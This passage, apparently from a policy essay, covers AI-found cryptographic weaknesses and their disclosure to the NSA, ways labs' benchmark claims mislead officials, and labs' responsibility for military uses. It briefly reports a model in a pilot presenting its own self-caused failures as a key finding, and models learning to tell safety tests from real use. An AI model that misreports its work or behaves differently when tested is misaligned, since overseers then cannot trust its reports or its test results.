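OpenAI and Anthropic reported these weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published the dates. Google also warned the government about its models' progress, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish report on an Axios story. The three companies reportedly told the NSA and CAISI that they could not yet break existing encryption but might be close, given enough computing power.

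On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to accelerate their migration immediately, calling the AI discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director separately confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers notes. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers had assumed it was about the papers because they had come out two days earlier.

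Nine large technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day. One was Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster schedule for retiring the old methods, but gave no dates.

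On 5 December the two companies gave their own account in a joint statement that OpenAI published. They had found the weaknesses separately. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers. For the undisclosed weaknesses, the companies supplied the finding, and the agencies worked with technology companies to supply the threat assessment and the instructions. The closest thing to a public second opinion comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he called the discovery new and "valid" and confirmed that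 it related to algorithms in use. His confirmation is useful, but it comes from a close ally's security agency and does not show how near a practical attack is.

### How a threat can be significant but not immediate

The two American statements sound inconsistent, but both can be true because some information must stay secret for a long time. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. They may therefore eventually read a message that nobody can read today.

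The cryptographer Michele Mosca's timing test makes this precise. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, migration takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. There is exposure if

*x* + *y* > *z*

and its length is *x* + *y* − *z*. In this invented example, migration takes five years, and a discovery cuts *z* from 15 years to eight.

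| Data | *x* | *x* + *y* | Exposure if *z* = 15 | Exposure if *z* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a card payment | 1 | 6 | None | None |
| A company's product plans | 7 | 12 | None | 4 years |
| The identity of an intelligence source | 30 | 35 | 20 years | 27 years |

Even with *z* = 8, nobody can read anything yet, and the card payments are never exposed. An official thinking about the whole internet can fairly say there is no immediate and widespread threat. But an intelligence agency faces 27 years of exposure, so the threat to it is significant. The agencies' wording would also fit an attack so expensive that only a state could use it, and only against a few targets.

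Migration cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. If the intelligence agency switched its encryption overnight, *y* would be zero, but the exposure would still be 22 years. The agency would have to assume that a rival could eventually read recordings made up to 22 years ago, and it would need to start protecting the people named in them now.

A faster migration can still prevent the exposure of shorter-lived secrets. If "several years out" meant four years for OpenAI and Anthropic, data with *x* = 7 and *z* = 8 would have been exposed for three years, because *x* + *y* would have been 11. With migration in six months, *x* + *y* is 7.5, which is less than *z*, so the data would not be exposed.

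For signatures, the test is whether *y* exceeds *z*, because recording old signatures does not help an attacker, who has to forge one while devices still trust the old method. Some equipment checks signatures in hardware, though, so its *y* may be its whole remaining life. If *z* = 8, a radar with 20 years of service left could accept forged software for the last 12. This is why the NSA wants operators to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware, which MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says may be impossible to update after purchase. From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

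Some of the work is much quicker. According to the NSA, upgrading web servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, often takes only configuration changes (iTnews, *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*). The agency requires the highest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards whose foundations Anthropic now trusts slightly less. The requirement is sensible because a known weakness in the old methods matters more than a remote doubt about the new ones. But agencies may have to migrate again, so they should buy systems that can change algorithms cheaply.

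The official deadlines are hard to judge from outside. Federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk. Britain's targets are 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for everything. Whitehouse considers that timetable sufficient, while Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, says 2031 is too long to wait. Who is right depends on *z*, and the best evidence about *z* is in the secret findings. Officials could publish a planning date, such as "assume that attacks are practical by 2034", without describing the method. That would give rivals a clue about how strong the discovery is, but it would help organisations work out which data to protect first.

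### The request to suspend research

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report that AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays. The Financial Times described a narrower request, under which only tightly defined teams would continue the work, in close coordination with the agency. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the request came before the public rumours began. Axios reported that Google was also asked, but could not establish which companies complied. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. All these accounts describe a request rather than an order, but it is unclear how free the companies were to refuse.

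In their joint statement, the companies responded to the request without mentioning it. Citing the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this to mean that they were continuing their tests. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

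The NSA's worry is reasonable, since a spy could steal any new attack method stored on a company's computers. But if the work stopped completely, nobody would learn which systems to replace first, and the new standards would go untested by the strongest available tools just as the world came to depend on them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because it earns trust by surviving such attempts. The narrower request would keep most of that benefit while reducing the number of people who could leak a method.

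### Whom to tell, and how much

A company should first tell whoever can fix the problem. For HAWK, that meant its designers. No single owner can fix a weakness in the mathematics of deployed encryption, so it makes sense to start with the government and the few firms that can change the encryption on a great deal of traffic at once. Whitehouse says 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

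Reporting to the NSA is complicated because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs. Its public push for migration suggests that the agency put defence first this time. Even so, a company should also tell a civilian body, as the three companies reportedly did with CAISI.

The next choice is how many people may see the method. A smaller group is less likely to leak it but more likely to miss mistakes. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen publicly claimed to have found an efficient quantum attack on lattice problems, and other experts found an error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. An error in a secret finding might survive for much longer. In this case a mistake would do fairly little harm, since organisations have to replace the old methods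 anyway because of quantum computers. A secret and mistaken finding would do much more harm if it made governments abandon a sound new standard.

A warning can go out well before the attack method is published, provided people can act on the warning. The NSA could tell operators to migrate without explaining the weakness because replacements had existed since 2024. If the companies had broken ML-KEM instead, a warning would have alarmed everyone and left them with fewer replacements to migrate to. Following CIRG's advice that NIST standardise a wider range of designs, even less efficient ones, would make the next such warning more useful.

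Allies need to hear early because they share secrets, and a message that one of them encrypts badly can expose them all. Britain publicly supported the American assessment within a day and evidently knew enough to vouch for the discovery. How much other allies knew is unclear.

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a method helps attackers at once, while defenders need years to respond. But secrecy about mathematics seldom lasts, as GCHQ found when outsiders reinvented its public-key cryptography within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that other capable laboratories could do the same. If Chinese models are seven to nine months behind, and their developers look in the right place, secrecy might give defenders less than a year. Federal agencies have about four years to move even their most important systems. Secrecy can therefore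 give defenders a head start, but it probably won't last until they have finished.

Defensive measures also reveal information. Mowshowitz notes that on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. They may have had several reasons, but a rival will study whatever large companies replace first.

Secrecy also hides evidence that some systems are secure. Chris Peikert, another CIRG member, had urged AI companies in November to publish the attacks that failed, since uncertainty about what AI can break may drive people away from sound schemes. CIRG likewise asks laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A complete list would be risky now, because any widely used system missing from it would look broken. The companies could start with the post-quantum standards, which they have already said are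 unaffected by the undisclosed weaknesses.

Congress had no established role in these disclosures. Hours before Anthropic published the lattice papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing with the two companies and the agencies. Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses that AI uncovers. That process could specify which civilian and intelligence bodies receive a report and set a date for warning allies. It could also make secrecy expire after, say, six months unless someone outside the company and the NSA agrees to renew it.

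## Checking evidence that comes from an interested party

Cryptographers outside Anthropic could check its lattice papers line by line. But most of what a laboratory tells a defence ministry comes without a proof, so the ministry has to rely on tests that the laboratory designed, ran and chose to report, usually with a stake in the result.

### What the companies stand to gain

A laboratory may be selling to the ministry it advises. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that democratic societies should be able to use AI in areas such as cyber defence. That position is reasonable, but it also helps OpenAI sell to governments. Kara recounts that OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon came right after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ended its agreements with that company. Other suppliers could see from the dispute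 that they might lose contracts if they displeased a government customer.

Laboratories also need investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treats the benchmark scores of Claude Fable 5.2 as good news for the company's expected stock market debut. Laboratories also want particular rules, as in the argument over computing thresholds, and they compete with the other firms on their charts. The first principle of OpenAI's programme for other governments is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership", and the second is to build a coalition for American-built AI. A company with those aims has a reason to describe Chinese laboratories as close behind and dangerous, whether or not they are.

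Companies also have incentives to understate capabilities and problems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate to report incidents that could hurt their reputation. A company can also lose a product if a weakness becomes known. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, when officials learned of a way around its safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

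The market corrects some of this. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, suggests that government buyers tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, so selling to them may reward safe and reliable products. But this incentive works only if the buyer can notice a failure. An air force will soon find out if a planning tool is bad, but it can't check a forecast about Chinese sensors in 2035 until long after it signs the contract.

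### OpenAI's reasoning scores

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. MindStudio, a software company, objected to the chart of the score because OpenAI had used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on the chart had run under less favourable conditions. MindStudio thought the adapter was fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

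The next version shows how much the set-up matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard set-up. Anthropic's model therefore leads when both use the standard set-up, but a buyer who compares its 79 with OpenAI's 100 will pick OpenAI's. The score of 100 is probably the better guide for a ministry that plans to run the model in OpenAI's own software, but it is the wrong number for ranking the two companies.

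OpenAI also announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Fable ran at its maximum setting, which makes it expensive, while Astra ran one level lower. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the test's organisers excluded nine in which a fallback model stepped in. These conditions don't make the claim false, but an official who saw only the headline could not tell how much of the gap came from the models rather than the test conditions.

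### Anthropic's risk threshold

The best-documented dispute in the other direction concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign. On 9 November 2026 the company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had this effect. Its central estimate, which Mowshowitz quotes, was that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range from 1.62 to 2.28. Out of 100 refits of the trend, 32 came out at 2 or more. The company's statement is defensible as a best guess but weak as an assurance, because a warning sign gives little warning if it applies only once a doubling is more likely than not.

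The next day, Anthropic updated the filing for its share sale and acknowledged that it had met the threshold. It explained that the policy covers progress it "observes or expects", and that it had relied on what it expected from future models. The filing and the system card therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they had different readers, and Anthropic had two reasons to be candid in the filing that did not apply to the system card. Investors can sue a company that hides a risk from them, and they may also like to hear that its research is accelerating.

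Outside reviewers had already raised doubts. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. It accepted the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

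Figures from the same company can also be exaggerated. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up for the company as a whole. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual staff.

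### How honest tests mislead

A company can report inaccurate results without meaning to. One common cause is weak elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many tasks only when given enough computing power for reasoning. A low score may therefore reflect how little computing power the tester used. Comparisons between companies suffer most, since each knows best how to run its own model. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely test under identical conditions, so it had to discard the results that were not comparable.

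The model may also have seen the test questions in training. To discourage memorising, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, raised the share of hidden questions in its index from 20 to 45 percent. It changed the mix of tests at the same time. In one week, Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to zero, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. An official who bought a model based on the ranking early that week could have had reason to doubt the choice days later.

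Answer keys contain mistakes too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of expert problems. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically meaningless. A physicist who got everything right would have scored about 84 percent. A model that scored much higher would have had to reproduce the errors, which would suggest that it had seen the key. Such flaws seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others.

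The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) notes that models are also learning to tell safety tests from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Even a sound benchmark can be a poor guide to work outside it. Epoch AI gave models jobs from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In one pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. The model presented these failures as a key finding about the systems it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, none met Epoch's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged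 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

Epoch's tasks show that two models with the same benchmark scores can differ by 17 points at work, but the tasks are few and come from one research group, so they do not show how either model would serve a navy. A score of 82 percent is still a failure if the rest matters. For example, a supply plan that meets 82 percent of a staff officer's requirements may still depend on the wrong bridge.

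In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader version of this criticism. He argues that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in daily work at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is valuable because it concerns real work, but it comes from the companies themselves.

Conditions vary more in military use than in office work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting system that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training on many landscapes does not fully solve the problem. If engineers test the system only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it can get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

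Finally, a model may not give the same answer twice, as Jensen and colleagues found with their nuclear questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between changes from one run to the next and changes caused by rewording details that should not matter. If a test's results are unstable, they cannot predict what the model will do even when the same test is repeated.

Companies can choose whether to publish a model's accuracy on a single attempt or across repeated attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a test of financial and statistical analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving this stricter number. The average over single attempts could be anything from 62.5 percent, if the model always fails the other questions, to 92.5 percent, if it gets each of them right four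 times in five.

### Why accuracy is the wrong figure for a commander

Suppose a warning system examines radar tracks for signs of an attack. It detects 99 percent of real attacks (its sensitivity) and raises an alarm on 1 percent of harmless tracks (its false alarm rate). One track in 10,000 is a real attack. This is the base rate, which the manufacturer does not control.

In a million tracks there are 100 real attacks, and the system catches 99. It also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless tracks, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are for real attacks. The company can still truthfully call the system 99 percent accurate, because it classifies 990,000 of the million tracks correctly.

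| System | Overall accuracy | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.00% | 99 of 100 | 1% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 99.00% | 100 of 100 | 1% |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 99.99% | 99 of 100 | 50% |
| Never raises an alarm | 99.99% | 0 of 100 | No alarms |

The last two systems have the same accuracy, although one is very good and the other detects nothing. Having fewer false alarms greatly helps a commander decide whether to believe an alarm, but perfect sensitivity hardly helps.

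The test set can hide the problem. Real attacks are rare, so a laboratory will often build a test in which they are common. If half the test cases are attacks, 99 percent of the alarms are right. When the same system is used at a headquarters, only 1 percent of them are. In a severe crisis, the base rate might rise to one in 100, and half the alarms would be right. The laboratory can measure the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, but the armed forces have to supply the base rate.

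After an alarm that is right 1 percent of the time, an attack is about a hundred times as likely as it was before. That easily justifies a further check, but not a missile launch. If a second system with the same error rates checks every alarm independently, about half of the alarms that pass both are right. But if both systems learned from the same data and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 2 percent are right. Officials who buy a second system as a safeguard should therefore ask where its training data came from.

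A commander also needs to know the daily workload. At 1,000 tracks a day, the original system raises about ten alarms a day, but only about one alarm every ten days is real. After a few weeks of this, the crew may stop paying attention to the alarms.

### What each remedy can and cannot catch

| Remedy | What it adds | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government replication | Secret questions and realistic conditions | Tens of millions of dollars a year, and scarce experts | Errors that suit the government |
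| Independent evaluators | A judgment from people who do not sell the model | Weeks of work, and access that the company has to grant | Evidence the company withholds |
| Access to unreleased models | Earlier warning | A greater risk of leaks and theft | Models the company does not mention, and changes before release |
| Tests registered in advance | No choosing the flattering analysis afterwards | Little money, but less freedom to adapt the test | A badly designed test, or a private rehearsal |
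| Published records of forecasts | Evidence of whose judgment has been good | Years of record-keeping | Rare events and sudden changes |
| Panels from several firms | Rivals who know each other's tricks | Legal advice, and some risk to trade secrets | Biases that all the firms share |

The most direct check is for governments to replicate the results themselves, though this currently depends mostly on companies volunteering their models. The research centres proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo would cost $20 million to $50 million a year after the first year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the $30 billion hedge in the earlier submarine example, so price should not be the obstacle.

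Governments also have reasons to distort the results. A ministry that has bought a model wants the purchase to look wise. A navy gains from a frightening estimate of *k* if it wants a new submarine, or from a reassuring one if it wants to protect an old programme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers may overestimate the effect of AI weapons to avoid investing too little. CSET adds that the US government might want to keep frontier capabilities ambiguous for a time, although too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. Ideally, the agency that repeats a test should neither buy the model nor stand to gain funding from an alarming result.

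Independent evaluators avoid some of these pressures. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card because it included newer, unreleased models. But Anthropic had invited METR and redacted much of its evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right decision. Nobody without access to the redacted evidence can tell whether he is right. Officials with clearances could ask to read the full version.

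Evaluators also have to take some things on trust. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, its confidence that the results were not misleading depended partly on the company's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI will allow some form of this too, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Evaluators working inside a company should see more than visitors do, though after a year there they may start to adopt its assumptions. CSET wants outside researchers to have legal protection so that a company cannot sue them or close their accounts over an unwelcome finding.

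Access to an unreleased model is most useful if testers know how it differs from the one customers will get. The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the released model, so the test results could overstate the released model's ability. For an official worried about what the company can do internally, those results were more relevant than results from the released model.

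Registering a test means giving a third party the model version, the method of analysis and the threshold before anyone runs it. METR's study shows why this would help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when they included other companies' models. With a threshold of 2, someone who chose the analysis afterwards could place Anthropic above or below it. Registration takes little effort, but a company can run the test privately first and register it only if the result is favourable, which would be almost impossible to detect for a model that no outsider can use.

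An official can use records of past forecasts to test forecasters rather than models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic, the interested party, came closer than the independent forecasters. This is only one case, but it shows that independence does not guarantee accuracy, so an official should want to see the records of both groups.

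Panels from several firms are good at spotting unequal test conditions, since each firm knows how it would skew a chart in its own favour. They are also feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But American AI companies would all benefit from larger defence budgets and from alarm about China, so they have little reason to challenge each other on those subjects. A panel that judges claims about a foreign rival should include people from universities and allied governments.

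### Questions to ask of any laboratory claim

1. What does the company gain if we believe this, and would it have told us the opposite result?
2. Which version of the model did it test, with what settings and tools, and did competing models get the same treatment?
3. Who chose the test and the threshold, and did they write both down before they saw any results?
4. Could the model have seen the questions in training, and has anyone checked the answers?
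5. How often is the model right on every one of five tries, including when we reword the question?
6. At the base rate we expect in the field, how many false alarms will we get for each real one?
7. What did outside reviewers ask to see and not get?
8. What did the company and its reviewers predict last time, and what happened?
9. What would our own office gain from believing it?

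## Where a company's responsibility ends

Better checks would protect officials from bad evidence, but they would not determine what a laboratory owes to the people its work affects. Pruet and colleagues write that AI companies "are not responsible for international security". That claim is true in some senses of "responsible" and false in others.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a private firm sells a navy a sea chart that leaves out a reef, and a captain who trusts the chart runs aground. We can ask four questions about the firm:

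1. Cause: did its mistake help to bring about the wreck? Yes.
2. Office: was it the firm's job to keep the ship safe? No, that was the captain's job.
3. Moral care: should it have checked the chart? Yes, because it knew that sailors would rely on it.
4. Legal liability: can a court make it pay? That depends on the law and the contract.

The same questions separate the true and false parts of OpenAI's claim.

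| Kind of responsibility | Question for an AI company | Is OpenAI's claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Do its choices change what states can do to each other? | No |
| Office | Has anyone elected or appointed it to keep the peace? | Yes |
| Moral care | Should it try to avoid harm to peace that it can foresee? | No |
| Legal liability | Can a court or regulator penalise it for the international effects of its work? | Largely, under present law |

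Pruet and colleagues themselves supply some of the evidence on cause. They think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. The sentence in which they deny that companies are responsible also gives companies a part in "shepherding technologies" so that leaders can cope. They evidently mean to deny only that companies hold public office. They are right about that, because OpenAI cannot sign a treaty or command a fleet, and voters did not choose its board.

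A company still has responsibilities when someone else makes the final decision. A firm that makes nautical charts, for example, has to look for reefs even though it does not steer the ship.

### When informing is itself an act

Facts that a company supplies can help its country's rivals, although OpenAI's paper treats supplying them as the safe part of a company's job. Suppose a rival navy knows of four possible ways to detect submarines, only one of which works. It can try one a year, so it needs two and a half years on average to find the right one. A laboratory then mentions in a system card that its model has made good progress with the method that works. The rival tries that method first and finishes in one year, a year and a half sooner than it would have on average, even though the laboratory published no technical detail.

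Silence also has a drawback, because the navy of the laboratory's own country would lose an early warning. Briefing the navy privately looks better, although the rival may notice if the navy suddenly starts spending on countermeasures. People who disagree about what companies owe would handle this case differently.

### Should companies only inform?

One view is that elected governments should make security decisions, with companies helping to inform them. OpenAI took roughly this position in July, when it wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* goes further, arguing that officials who answer to the president and the public must control the conduct of war. Voters can remove those officials but not a company's chief executive.

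This is a good argument about who should decide on war, but the laboratory still has to work out what to do with its system card. It has chosen to run the test, and it must choose whom to tell before any official can decide anything. It could show the government every finding with an obvious military use and give officials time to object. But a navy might want to suppress a finding that makes its submarines look like a poor investment, so the laboratory should be free to take the same finding to legislators with security clearance.

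The view also assumes an accountable government. In its July principles, OpenAI leaves hard choices about force and privacy to governments only as long as they are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. That condition requires the company to judge governments, so even a company that only wants to inform must make some political choices.

### Do companies share responsibility?

Others hold that companies share responsibility for the results because they choose what to build, how fast to build it and who may buy it. The usual reply is that a competitor would do the same a few months later. This may be true, but in the submarine case a few months are valuable, and a rival gains them only because somebody published first. Also, if three laboratories each excuse themselves by pointing to the other two, nobody is responsible for what all three cause.

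This view gives the best answer for the system card. The laboratory should leave the method's name out and brief the navy instead, because it can do so easily and can foresee that naming the method will help a rival.

A sensible limit is to hold a laboratory responsible only for harm that it can foresee from what it already knows and can reduce by its own precautions. A laboratory that tried to weigh every strategic effect of its work would need secret intelligence and would soon be running its own foreign policy. The government should judge questions beyond that limit, such as whether a warning about submarines would frighten a rival into attacking.

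### Should companies refuse some military work?

A company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it cannot vouch for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument to the Pentagon in January 2026. He wrote that the company's limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's military expertise. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons because Anthropic knows better than most how often Claude makes mistakes.

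Anthropic's argument about surveillance is partly technical too, because it thinks Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also argues that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. This second argument is political, and although it may be correct, a company has no more authority to settle it than any citizen has.

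A company that sets conditions on how its technology is used would have a veto over military operations, as critics claim, only if no other company could supply that technology. When there are several suppliers, a buyer refused by one goes to another, so refusing does more to keep the company's conscience clear than to protect people from the weapon.

Refusing military contracts does little in the submarine case, because the laboratory could still help the rival through a public system card. It could refuse to run the test at all, but then its own navy would learn nothing either.

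### Should the state control the most capable systems?

A government that owned the best models could classify the submarine result and release it in a way that suited its diplomacy. It could also guard the model as it guards warheads. Supporters of state ownership can add that decisions of this size should not belong to "a small group of private actors", a phrase from OpenAI's July principles, although OpenAI does not propose a state takeover.

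Secrecy would not fully solve the problem, because rivals can also learn from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. A rival that saw American papers on one kind of sensor disappear could draw a similar conclusion.

State control would also concentrate a great deal of power. OpenAI's principles warn that powerful AI in the hands of any government can weaken the checks on that government. Outside researchers would find it harder to catch mistakes, and a state laboratory would have no competitors to embarrass it. A rival might also see a state programme as a weapons programme, which would make an attack more likely.

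A government can intervene without taking full ownership. The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a model and asked others to suspend cryptography research. Powers like these seem better than full ownership if a court or legislature reviews their use. They let the state stop a dangerous release, while full ownership would also make it the only judge of its own systems.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

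The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes from a contract that grants that permission. The company says three red lines still hold: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores.

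The contract's clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control, the clause would seem to forbid less. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes do not matter. The published wording supports this for one weapons directive, which it cites by date. It also names several laws on surveillance and policing but does not exclude later amendments to them, so OpenAI's answer depends on the rest of the contract.

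On 2 March, a few days after signing, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The department also confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. The added text covers "deliberate" tracking, so it may not protect Americans whose data the system collects by accident.

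OpenAI's July principles cover all its national security and police work. The company will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability;
- uses that evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability.

A lot depends on the word "appropriate". The principles do not require a person to approve each action, but people must make informed choices about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits. For example, a commander might authorise drones to attack any mobile radar inside a 20-kilometre square for the next six hours. The drones could then pick out the individual vehicles themselves, and the principles would apparently allow this after "heightened scrutiny". The principles do not rule out targeting work in general, and they do not distinguish between offensive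 and defensive operations.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the July principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but that flat ban comes from OpenAI's description of its Pentagon contract. The principles are looser. OpenAI says the two are consistent, which is true if the contract is just stricter, but the next customer might be held only to the principles.

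OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into a kind of case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company, where secrecy allows, but it does not promise to publish them. Outsiders will therefore know the rule but not how OpenAI applies it.

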